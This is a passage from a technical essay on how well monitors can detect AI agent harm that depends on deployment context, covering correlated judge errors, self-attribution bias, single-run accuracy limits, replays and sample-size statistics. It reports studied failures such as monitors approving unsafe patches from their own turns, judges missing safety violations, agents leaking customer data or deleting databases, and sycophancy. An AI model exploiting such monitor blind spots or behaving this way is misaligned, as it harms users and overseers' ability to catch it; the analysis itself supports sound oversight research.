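*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports figures for newer models asked to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of 400 pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference to the correlation, but choosing judges of different ability lowered it greatly. The errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

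Faulty labels could explain part of the 0.56. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little effect, but they report this check for their main panel of small models, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For judges that are wrong on only 8% of the pairs, even a few bad labels would account for much of their shared error.

To see what these correlations would mean for monitoring, suppose that the developer's model misses 20% of harmful actions. If a monitor also misses 20%, both would miss 4% of the actions if their errors were independent, and 13% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With a weaker monitor that misses 34%, roughly the error rate of the small models, both would miss only 8% if the correlation were 0.07. The weaker monitor would then be the better second observer, although it would probably raise many more false alarms. These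 figures are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the correlations carry over from quiz questions and response pairs to agent traces.

Sometimes the monitor is the same model as the agent. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve an unsafe code patch. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch did not have this effect.

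Developers can partly avoid this blind spot by showing the action to the monitor in a fresh conversation. They can also easily miss it in testing, because the bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just generated, and developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by others.

### Asking a different question

Two observers with the same record and the same weaknesses can reach different conclusions if they look for different things. *The Oversight Gap* describes an experiment by Xu (2026) in which nine models read short sessions where an assistant told a customer a piece of personal data. The models had to decide whether the data belonged to somebody else. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program identified every case, but the models averaged about 60%, where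 guessing would give 50%.

Xu then told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, and their average rose from 59% to 84%. In a control version, the customer's own value and the leaked one were interchangeable by construction, and the models stayed at chance even with the instruction. The data processing inequality implies that no future model will do better on the control. The models tested ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones might need less help with the easy cases.

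Xu divides a monitor's shortfall into three parts. The first is information missing from the record. The second is information that only an observer with particular knowledge can recognise. For example, a leaked address may look plausible, and only the bank's own database shows that it belongs to another customer. The third is information that the monitor could have recognised but did not use. Better instructions reduce only the third part, while another observer with the right background knowledge can reduce the second.

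An error in Xu's own research is an even stronger argument for asking a different question. Two frontier models had approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the benchmark. A sign test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. The bias invalidated three of the paper's findings. It had become apparent only when somebody counted across pairs, because each pair looked fine by itself.

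The same applies to contextual correlates. A monitor that rereads the developer's traces one at a time to check each for harmful actions is probably repeating the developer's work. But it may be the first to sort the existing verdicts by words in the system prompt.

### Adding runs and channels

A second observer may also have a larger record. The extra runs help if the record contains the context or a proxy for it, but not in the two worlds where the context is deleted. They help most when a deployer's own runs all take place in C, because the deployer needs someone else's runs outside C for comparison.

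An agent's written reasoning and its internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) can't add information about the context if the record already contains the model's complete input. This is because the model's only information about the context comes from that input and from its training. The reasoning and activations can help when the input is lost, for instance if the reasoning mentions a system prompt that nobody stored. They may also provide evidence about the harm, such as a sign that the agent recognised an action as forbidden.

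Server logs and later outcomes come from outside the model, so they can contain facts that were never in its input. A database log shows whether a delete command reached live data, and a complaint a month later may show that an apparently successful run did damage. These sources are worth adding when a record doesn't show the consequences of the agent's actions.

More evidence does not guarantee better verdicts, though, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found with *Claw-Eval*, a suite of 300 agent tasks. It grades agents using their traces, logs kept by the services they called, and a snapshot of the final state. Eighty-six of the tasks forbid certain actions, such as emailing someone the agent was not authorised to contact, and a program searches the tool calls and service logs for violations. The researchers compared this program with a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read the full transcript,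 including every tool call, and the grader's source code. Across runs by 14 agent models, the judge missed 37 of the 96 safety violations that the program found.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the judge had missed violations because it had not seen the service logs. They gave it the complete logs as well for the 27 violations from five of the agent models, 12 of which it had missed. It missed the same 12 again and raised two false alarms on 50 clean cases, where it had raised none before. Two human reviewers, who saw all the evidence but not which system had flagged what, agreed with the program on all 12.

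An ideal observer can't do worse with more evidence, because it can ignore whatever is useless. But a real monitor has to find the relevant line in a longer text and apply the rule to it. The program always compares every recipient with the list of permitted ones, whereas the judge applied the rules unreliably and sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. The logs were useful to the program, which also reads them.

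The comparison is limited because it used one judge, a fairly small model, and never gave it the snapshots. The 27 cases are also, by definition, violations that the program can find, so they offer no evidence about harms for which nobody has written a rule. A judge model might be better than the program at finding those.

Xu's experiments separate the effect of having evidence from the effect of being told how to use it. Six models given the customer's true stored value, but not told to compare it with what the assistant had said, averaged 68%. With that instruction, all six scored 100%. The Claw-Eval judge had both the rules and the evidence and still failed, probably because it had to apply many rules to long transcripts, while Xu's models had only two values to compare.

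Labelling every trace with its department will therefore reveal a difference between departments only if somebody also counts the harmful runs under each label. An ordinary program does this counting more reliably than a language model.

### When a second observer helps

Let D be what the developer has already concluded and M what the second observer reports. The second observer adds information about W exactly when

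I(W; M | D) > 0,

that is, when someone who already knows the developer's conclusion would sometimes still change their estimate of W after hearing the report. If both observers worked only from the record R, the data processing inequality sets a limit on the addition:

I(W; M | D) ≤ I(W; R) − I(W; D).

The right-hand side is the information in the record minus what the developer has already extracted. A second observer of the same record therefore adds information if and only if it extracts some of what remains. To reveal a contextual correlate, the record must link context and harm, or proxies for them, in each run. The second observer must then make a comparison that the developer has not made, or make the same comparison with fewer or different errors. If the observer also has another record, R′, the limit rises to I(W; R, R′) − I(W; D), but the observer still has to use the new evidence.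 In practice, the observer's report must also change a decision, such as which runs to inspect, without overwhelming reviewers with false alarms.

In the running example, suppose the developer has the agent's commands but no label for access to a live server, and watches only the overall rate. A similar model that rereads the million runs for harm may find a few missed cases, but it will not find the correlate. A short program that counts the existing verdicts by server name could show 3 harmful runs per 10,000 on live servers and 1 per 10,000 elsewhere. There are too few harmful runs for this difference to be conclusive, but the developer would know where to look next. If a privacy filter has removed the server names and left no other proxy, neither the model nor the program can find the difference. The useful second observer is then the bank, which knows which of its runs had access to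 a live server.

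## Why one run cannot show dependence on context

The bank can help because "the agent does more harm on live servers" is a claim about two groups of runs. The trace of a single run can prove that the agent deleted a database, but even a better monitor couldn't prove from that run that the agent would have been less likely to delete one on a test machine, because that depends on other runs. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory before language models existed.

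### Properties of sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) treated a system as the set of all the runs, or traces, it could produce. Some requirements apply to each run separately. For example, a single run can break the rule "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file", whatever happens in the other runs. Such a requirement is called a trace property, and is formally defined as the set of acceptable traces.

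A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each representing an acceptable system. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. A slow run may be acceptable if most other runs are fast, so nobody can judge it in isolation. A limit on an agent's rate of harm works the same way, and so does the requirement that the rate be equal inside and outside context C.

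For some hyperproperties, two runs are enough to prove a violation. Suppose a deterministic system must not reveal secrets to ordinary users. If two runs differ only in the secret input and an ordinary user sees different outputs, the system has leaked something, even though a secure system could have produced either run on its own. Clarkson and Schneider showed that a check on two runs can always be turned into an ordinary check on one larger system made of two copies of the original. A monitor that has both runs therefore needs no special ability to compare them.

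In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times for salary negotiation advice for candidates who differed only in their first names and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salaries to men on average. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. If a model tells a woman to ask for $140,000 and an equally qualified man to ask for $150,000, either figure could be sensible advice, and someone who sees only one of them has no reason to object.

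Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether her figure is too low or his is too high. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) makes the same point about contradictory forecasts. At least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

When the coding agent deletes a live database, the harmful act is in the trace, and a good monitor can flag it without seeing any other run, although that run alone cannot show that the deletion depends on C. A developer can therefore study database deletions by counting flagged runs in each context. Counting flagged runs would find nothing in the salary example, because no single answer contains a harmful act and the harm consists of the difference between answers. Harm that builds up over several steps, as in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, is a third case, because a monitor needs the whole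 run to detect it but doesn't need a second one.

Rates also differ from the secrets example because no finite number of runs can disprove a claim about a rate with certainty. Clarkson and Schneider point out that later fast runs can always bring a high mean response time back down. Likewise, three harmful runs among 10,000 in context C are unlikely if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, but they don't contradict it. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes other requirements that no monitor can settle from a finite observation without further knowledge of the system. For an agent's harm rate, a monitor can at best show that one explanation is much more probable than another.

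### The accuracy limit for a single run

Xu's experiments on leaked customer data showed how much monitors depend on their instructions. Xu also calculated how well any monitor can do with one run. In this calculation, the monitor must decide whether the run came from a system that meets the requirement, with distribution P₀ over traces, or from one that violates it, with distribution P₁.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of violating runs that the monitor flags and the share of compliant runs that it passes. A monitor that never flags anything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its ordinary accuracy could be 99.99% if violations were rare enough, so balanced accuracy is the fairer measure here.

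The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁. This is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same trace. Let A be the set of traces that the monitor flags. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P₁(A) − P₀(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

The last step follows from the definition, since P₁(A) − P₀(A) can't exceed the largest such difference. A monitor that decides partly at random averages this difference over several choices of A, so its average can't exceed the largest difference either.

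Take an assistant that sometimes gives one customer another customer's data, and a monitor that sees only the value it gave.

- If the leaked values look exactly like correct ones, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 50%.
- If half the leaks are obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, and the rest look exactly like correct values, TV is 0.5. The best monitor flags the obvious half and raises no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.
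- If every leak is obviously of the wrong kind, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible.

Real differences between contexts are often hard to detect from one output. In the study by Born and colleagues, the gap between men's and women's recommended salaries ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the recommendations roughly follow a bell curve, a guess at the candidate's gender based on one recommended salary would be right at most 53% to 61% of the time.

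The running example is far more extreme. Suppose that the harm rate in C is either 1 in 10,000, as elsewhere, or 3 in 10,000, and that harmful runs look the same in both cases. TV is then 0.0002. A monitor that sees one run from C can tell which rate applies with a balanced accuracy of at most 50.01%, even if it recognises every harmful action. A high score at detecting harm therefore does not show that a monitor can detect a contextual correlate.

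### Imagined and executed second runs

The limit applies to an ideal monitor that knows both distributions, and language models can fall well short of it. On the easy leaks described earlier, where the limit is 100%, Xu's nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Telling the models what to check raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the limit, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* also found that more capable models were not automatically better monitors.

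When the leaked and correct values are interchangeable, such instructions can't help. Xu therefore ran the same request again with the other customers' data changed. If the assistant's answer also changes, it depends on another customer's data. Xu gave some monitors both runs, with or without a rule to compare the stated values. Other monitors received only one run and had to imagine the second before applying the rule.

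Xu repeated this with 16-turn agent sessions and with a test of sycophancy, which is when an assistant's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. In the second run of the sycophancy test, Xu reversed the user's opinion. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

| Test | One run | Imagined second run, with rule | Executed second run, no rule | Executed second run, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
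| Leaks, short sessions | 50.5% | 50.4% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Leaks, 16 turns | 49.8% | 50.4% | 55.9% | 86.3% |
| Sycophancy | 49.6% | 50.2% | 80.6% | 83.9% |

Imagining a second run had to fail on this test because the monitor makes up the imagined run from the record it already has, and by the data processing inequality this can't add information. In Xu's breakdown for the leaks, the models gave the value they had already seen as the imagined run's result in 62% of cases. They predicted the true value only 1.2% of the time, although random guessing among the four possible values would have been right 25% of the time. When they imagined a different value, the rule required them to block the session, but they did so only 15% of the time.

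Xu also let the models answer that a case was impossible to verify, which was always the correct answer here, but they chose it only 12.6% of the time. Otherwise they tended towards one verdict or the other. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. A company that used either model would see confident verdicts that contain no information about leaks.

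An executed second run helped a lot, but unevenly. With the rule, individual models scored between 70% and 100% on the short leak sessions and between 50% and 100% on sycophancy. The rule lowered GPT-4o's sycophancy score from 99% to 89%. When Xu lengthened the leak sessions from 2 turns to 64, two of seven models lost up to 39 points and the other five held steady or improved. Anyone using this method has to test the specific monitor on the comparison it will make, at realistic session lengths.

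The limit follows from a few lines of arithmetic, but the experimental percentages are less certain. They come from a single-author preprint that used mostly synthetic data and no real agent framework or memory system. The pattern also held on traces from real server software with a known fault, where the second run and the rule brought the average to 92.6%.

Such results can be fragile. An earlier version of the benchmark was biased towards larger or later leaked values, and before Xu removed this bias, models that had the customer's true value but no rule appeared to score 90% instead of 68%. A model that Xu had described as beyond rescue turned out to reach 79%. Xu deserves credit for reporting these mistakes openly, but nobody else has yet repeated the corrected experiments.

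### Randomness and the number of replays

Two runs can prove a dependence on context only if the agent would do the same thing twice in an unchanged context, and real agents often don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, with ten attempts at each task under each configuration. Some runs used temperature 0, which should remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. The results still varied, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests.

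Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On the 37% that it solved only some of the time, trying again could turn a success into a failure. If a tester adds a sentence to the system prompt and the next run fails, the added sentence may not have caused the failure.

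The remedy is to repeat both versions and compare how often each outcome occurs. Unchanged replays show how much outcomes vary without the change. For instance, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restored failed runs to an earlier state and compared five continuations after a corrected action with five after the original action.

The number of replays needed depends on how much the agent's behavior differs between the two contexts. Suppose an agent chooses option A with probability 1/2 in one context and 1/2 + ε in the other, where ε is small. With k replays in each context, the standard error of the observed difference is about √(1/(2k)). For ε to be twice the standard error, k has to be 2/ε². Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points therefore takes about 200 replays in each context, and a difference of 1 point takes about 20,000. Xu proves that for outcomes near 50%, the number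 of replays must grow as 1/ε² whatever test is used.

The salary advice follows the same pattern. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a conventional test would need about 50 answers for each gender if the gap were 0.56 standard deviations, but about 800 if it were 0.14. Quartering the gap multiplies the number of answers needed by 16.

Strong dependence takes far fewer runs to detect. In Xu's leak experiments, each replay used other customers' data with four possible values, and a leak stayed hidden only if every replay drew the same value. The ideal balanced accuracy is 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. The monitors came within about a percentage point of these figures when they compared only the stated value.

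### Comparing one field or everything

A monitor that compares two runs also needs a way to separate differences that matter from those that don't. An assistant may give the same address in different words, and a coding agent may read the same files in a different order. A rule that flags any difference would flag nearly every pair of runs, while a narrow rule would miss important differences that its author didn't anticipate.

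Xu measured this with answers that also mentioned a second, incidental detail, which could leak too. Monitors that compared only the main value caught 99.7% of the leaks in that value, with false alarms on 0.9% of the clean traffic, but they caught only 1.4% of the leaks in the second detail. Monitors told to compare everything caught 90.4% of the leaks in the second detail but raised false alarms on 75.7% of the clean traffic. GPT-4o was the only monitor whose results fell between these, because it didn't follow the instruction literally. It raised false alarms on 6% of clean sessions but caught only 40% of the leaks in the second detail.

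More fields make the trade-off worse. If each field changes harmlessly with probability q, a monitor that compares s fields raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − q)ˢ. With q = 5% and 20 fields, this probability is 64%. If a leak is equally likely to be in any of 100 such fields, the best number to compare is about 20 by Xu's formula, with a balanced accuracy of only 54%. The formula assumes that fields vary independently, but real fields may not.

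This pessimistic result applies to a monitor that sees one pair of runs and flags any difference. With many runs from each context, a statistical test can show whether the outputs differ more between contexts than within them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach to check whether companies that offer a model over the internet are serving the original version. The test allowed for ordinary randomness, so it would wrongly flag an unchanged model only 5% of the time.

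A test that compares only a coarse feature, such as whether each answer is correct, misses changes that leave the accuracy the same. One that looks for exact duplicates may find none in a small sample of long answers. Counting the positions at which two answers had the same token (a word or part of one) worked better than either. With an average of ten answers per prompt, this method had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of modification, but it did much worse at detecting a small reduction in the model's numerical precision.

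Gao and colleagues were looking for modifications that affect the model's answers in general. A context that changes only 2 runs in 10,000 would barely shift a statistic that compares all the runs. Ordinary variation could therefore hide a dependence this weak, even if the test controls false alarms.

### Rare harm in context C

In the running example, the developer can avoid much of this difficulty because the harmful act is visible in the trace. The developer can compare how often the monitor classifies runs as harmful rather than harmless in each context. Ordinary runs sorted by context are enough for this comparison, without replays, and systems that search large collections of traces rely on the same fact. Replays are useful for the separate problem of testing whether C causes the harm.

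Comparing a single pair of runs worked well for Xu's leaks but would be almost useless here. If the rate of harmful runs is 3 in 10,000 inside C and 1 in 10,000 outside it, 99.96% of pairs with one run from each contain no harmful run. A monitor that compared the two runs in such a pair would correctly report no difference in harm, but it would miss the difference in rates.

The 1/ε² rule doesn't carry over unchanged either. With ε = 0.0002, it suggests something like 25 million runs, which is far too many. That rule describes outcomes near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. When harm is rare, a few extra cases stand out more. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that the number of samples depends instead on the Hellinger divergence, a different measure of the distance between two distributions. For two known harm rates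 p and q that are both small, it is approximately

½ × (√p − √q)².

The number of runs needed grows roughly as one divided by this quantity. For rates of 1 and 3 in 10,000, this gives about 37,000 runs. That is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the exact number depends on how much error the developer will accept, but it is clearly more than the 10,000 runs in C.

If the agent never did harm outside C, the problem would be even easier. Pensia and colleagues show that distinguishing a rate of 0 from a rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples, because a single harmful run rules out a rate of 0. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful run.

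Harm is hardest to detect when it is rare and appears only when runs are compared. Suppose the bank's customer assistant gives out another customer's plausible-looking address in 3 of every 10,000 runs. No single trace reveals the leak, so a monitor would have to replay every run with the other customers' data changed. At the false alarm rate of Xu's narrow comparison, checking 10,000 runs this way would raise about 90 false alarms and catch at most 3 real leaks. The bank would do better to check each address against its own database, which requires no second run and should raise far fewer false alarms.

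## How many runs reveal a weak dependence

Suppose the developer of the coding agent suspects that harmful runs are more likely in context C, where the agent has access to a live server, and knows which runs were in C. If 3 of the 10,000 runs in C were harmful, compared with 99 of the other 990,000, the developer has to decide whether chance could explain the difference.

### Three harmful runs instead of one

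A statistical test starts by assuming that there is no effect, which is called the null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis is that the agent does harm at the same rate inside and outside C. C contains 1% of all runs, and 102 runs were harmful in total, so we would expect 1.02 harmful runs in C if the null hypothesis were true.

When many runs each have the same small, independent chance of harm, the number of harmful runs approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k harmful runs is

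P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With λ = 1.02, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 harmful runs are 0.3606, 0.3678 and 0.1876, so the probability of 3 or more is 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, or about 8%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, so this one is not quite significant.

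The 8% is not the probability that C makes no difference, which also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand. Three harmful runs are about 3.5 times as likely if the rate is tripled in C as they are if C makes no difference. A developer who initially gave the tripling a 10% chance should now give it about 28%, which justifies a closer look but little more. The calculation assumes that the developer suspected C before counting. This matters because anyone who tries a hundred contexts will find several that look this bad by chance.

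Now suppose there are ten million runs with the same rates. C then has 30 harmful runs, compared with the 10.2 expected under the null hypothesis, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 4 in 10 million. The risk ratio is still 3, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

A 95% confidence interval shows how large the difference might be, which a p-value does not. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, a guide for neurologists, gives the exact method for Poisson counts. The lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would. Three harmful runs in 10,000 give an interval from 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000, so the agent could be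 slightly safer than usual in C or almost nine times as dangerous. Thirty harmful runs in 100,000 narrow the interval to between 2.0 and 4.3 per 10,000.

According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers who see intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect exists or doesn't. That is a good reason to give the bank the interval "0.6 to 8.8" instead of "not significant", which a manager may read as "safe".

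A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it gives a significant result when the difference has a particular size. With 10,000 runs in C, a significant result requires at least four harmful runs, so the power to detect a tripled rate is only 35%. With 100,000 runs, it is over 99%.

### Runs needed to compare two rates

The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever its mean, which leads to a simple sample-size formula. Let r₁ be the rate of harm in C, r₀ the rate outside it, and p the share of runs in C. To have 80% power at the 5% level, counting a difference in either direction, the gap between √r₁ and √r₀ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The total number of runs is then

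N ≈ 2 / [p(1 − p) × (√r₁ − √r₀)²].

For the running example, this gives 3.8 million runs, 38,000 of them in C. The earlier estimate of 37,000 is close to 38,000 because both calculations use the same squared difference of square roots.

*Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) gives a formula based on logarithms that would require only 2.2 million runs here, which is too few. An exact Poisson calculation gives only 50% power with 2.2 million runs and 79% with 3.8 million. Cundill and Alexander tested their Poisson formula on two groups of equal size, whereas here one group has 1% of the runs and very few harmful ones.

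The table changes one or two inputs at a time, starting from the running example.

| Rate outside C | Share of runs in C | Risk ratio | Total runs needed | Harmful runs expected in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3 | 3.8 million | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3 | 380,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 3 | 38 million | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 37 million | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 3 | 410,000 | 12 |
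| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 430,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2 | 12 million | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1.1 | 34 million | 1,800 |

The last column shows that the developer needs about 11 harmful runs in a rare context to detect a tripled rate there, so the total number of runs required depends on how often those harmful runs occur. In the last row, the context is common but the effect is small. Harm that is 10% more common in half of all runs takes 34 million runs to detect, even though the increase accounts for many more harmful runs than C does.

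By the formula, distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,660 prompts per language model. This agrees with an independent calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which gives 4,670.

Most agent experiments are far smaller than anything in the table. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer leak private information. Its main study, with 117 cases, had 80% power to detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points in the leakage rate. A deployment test with 50 cases could detect a difference of 17.2 points. These samples were adequate for the large differences in that paper, but the difference in the running example is 0.02 points.

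A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference it can reliably detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends setting it to the smallest change that would alter a decision, which may differ from the one the experimenter hopes to report. If the bank would withdraw the agent's access to live servers over a doubled rate, the developer should plan for 12 million runs rather than 3.8 million.

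A developer can also measure power by adding a known effect to its own data. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did this by making a random set of test cases fail under one of two conditions. For one agent, a standard test with one pass through the cases under each condition detected a planted effect of 3 percentage points 29.5% of the time, while a randomisation test with six passes under each condition detected it every time. These figures are only illustrative because all the passes came from the same pool of twelve, but planting effects is a good check on any power formula.

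### Contexts with no observed failures

Many contexts have no harmful runs. If the true rate is r, the probability that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without harm, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, says it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age. A deployment context is likewise a subgroup of runs. A context with 1,000 harmless runs could still have a harm rate of up to 30 per 10,000 runs, thirty times the ordinary rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a design for testing agents on computer networks, uses the rule to plan a few hundred runs per condition, so that zero failures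 would show the agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

Showing that a context has a harmful-run rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs with no harmful ones. A context with exactly that rate would produce three harmful runs on average and would have only a 5% chance of producing none. An ordinary context will therefore almost always fail this test, and only a much safer one is likely to pass.

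Kaur shows that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than observing one, when failures should have been common enough to see. In the running example, 10,000 harmless runs in C would have been about seven times as likely at the ordinary rate as at the tripled one. One harmful run among the 10,000 would still have favoured the ordinary rate, since the tripled rate should have produced about three.

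All of this assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an agent that takes food orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch. By the rule of three, at most 3% of conversations should have had a defect, yet human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

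The judge model behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect. Applying the rule of three to such a gate is therefore pointless.

### How false alarms hide the difference

Even a working monitor makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 0.1% in every context. For every 10,000 runs, the monitor then produces these flags on average:

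| | Harmful runs | Harmful runs flagged | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| Outside C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

The ratio of flags is 12.4 / 10.8, or about 1.15, although the true risk ratio is 3. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) gives a general formula for this dilution in medical databases. For rare harm, the formula amounts to multiplying the true risk ratio's excess over 1 by the share of flags outside C that are real. Here that share is 0.8 / 10.8, or 7.4%, so an excess of 2 shrinks to 0.15.

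A developer who compared only the raw flags would need 37 million runs instead of 3.8 million. False alarms cause nearly all of this increase. If the monitor still missed a fifth of the harm but never raised a false alarm, the ratio would remain 3 and 4.7 million runs would be enough. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* reaches the same conclusion about tests for uncommon diseases, where avoiding false positives matters more than catching every case. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the apparent ratio from 1.15 to 1.9.

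Alternatively, people can review the flags and reject the false alarms. If they do this accurately, the confirmed cases are 80% of the true cases in both contexts, and the ratio returns to 3. In simulations of vaccine studies, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found little or no bias when there were no false positives and sensitivity was equal in both groups.

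The 4.7 million runs would produce about 5,100 flags, fewer than 400 of them correct, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 850 hours. The developer can avoid most of this work by reviewing all of the roughly 58 flags from C and a random 1,000 of the others. This loses little precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of harmful runs in C.

Reviewing flags does not help if the monitor misses a larger share of the harm in one context than in another. If a monitor caught 90% of the harm in C and 30% elsewhere, the rate in C would look three times as high even if the true rates were equal and people confirmed every flag. Such a gap is plausible. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied was better at catching mistakes visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than mistakes that required comparing several messages, such as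 an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. If an agent mostly makes the second kind of mistake in long sessions, those sessions will look safer than they are.

Reading random unflagged runs is an impractical way to find harm the monitor missed, because only about one in 49,000 of them would be harmful. The developer could instead insert known harmful traces from both contexts and count how many the monitor flags in each, but this only works if those traces resemble the harm in real runs.

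Reviewers can introduce errors too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labeling form showed people the judge model's verdict, which the paper acknowledges can pull their answers towards it. Mixing in some unflagged runs and hiding the verdict and the context would reduce this problem.

A statistical correction avoids reviewing every flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a method from 1978 that amounts to

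true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

With the exact error rates from the table, this correction recovers 3 and 1 per 10,000. But the harm is so rare that a tiny error in the false positive rate ruins the estimate. A developer who used 0.11% instead of 0.10% would calculate a negative rate of harm outside C. In the recommender study, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero when there were only three labelled examples for estimating the false positive rate on one catalogue.

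*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Reusing labels across contexts requires the same assumption. If the false positive rate were 0.116% in C and 0.1% elsewhere, the monitor would produce the same excess of flags in C with no excess harm. For harm this rare, human confirmation is much safer than the formula.

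### Runs that fail together

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, but real runs often aren't. One broken script at the bank could cause all three harmful runs in C on the same afternoon. The developer would then have one incident in C, about as many as expected at the ordinary rate. Runs that use the same prompt template can also fail together because they contain the same ambiguous instruction.

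The formula that Kohli applied to judges with correlated errors works here too. If runs come in groups of average size m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by the design effect,

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. Kaur gives the example of prompts written from templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is only about half the nominal one.

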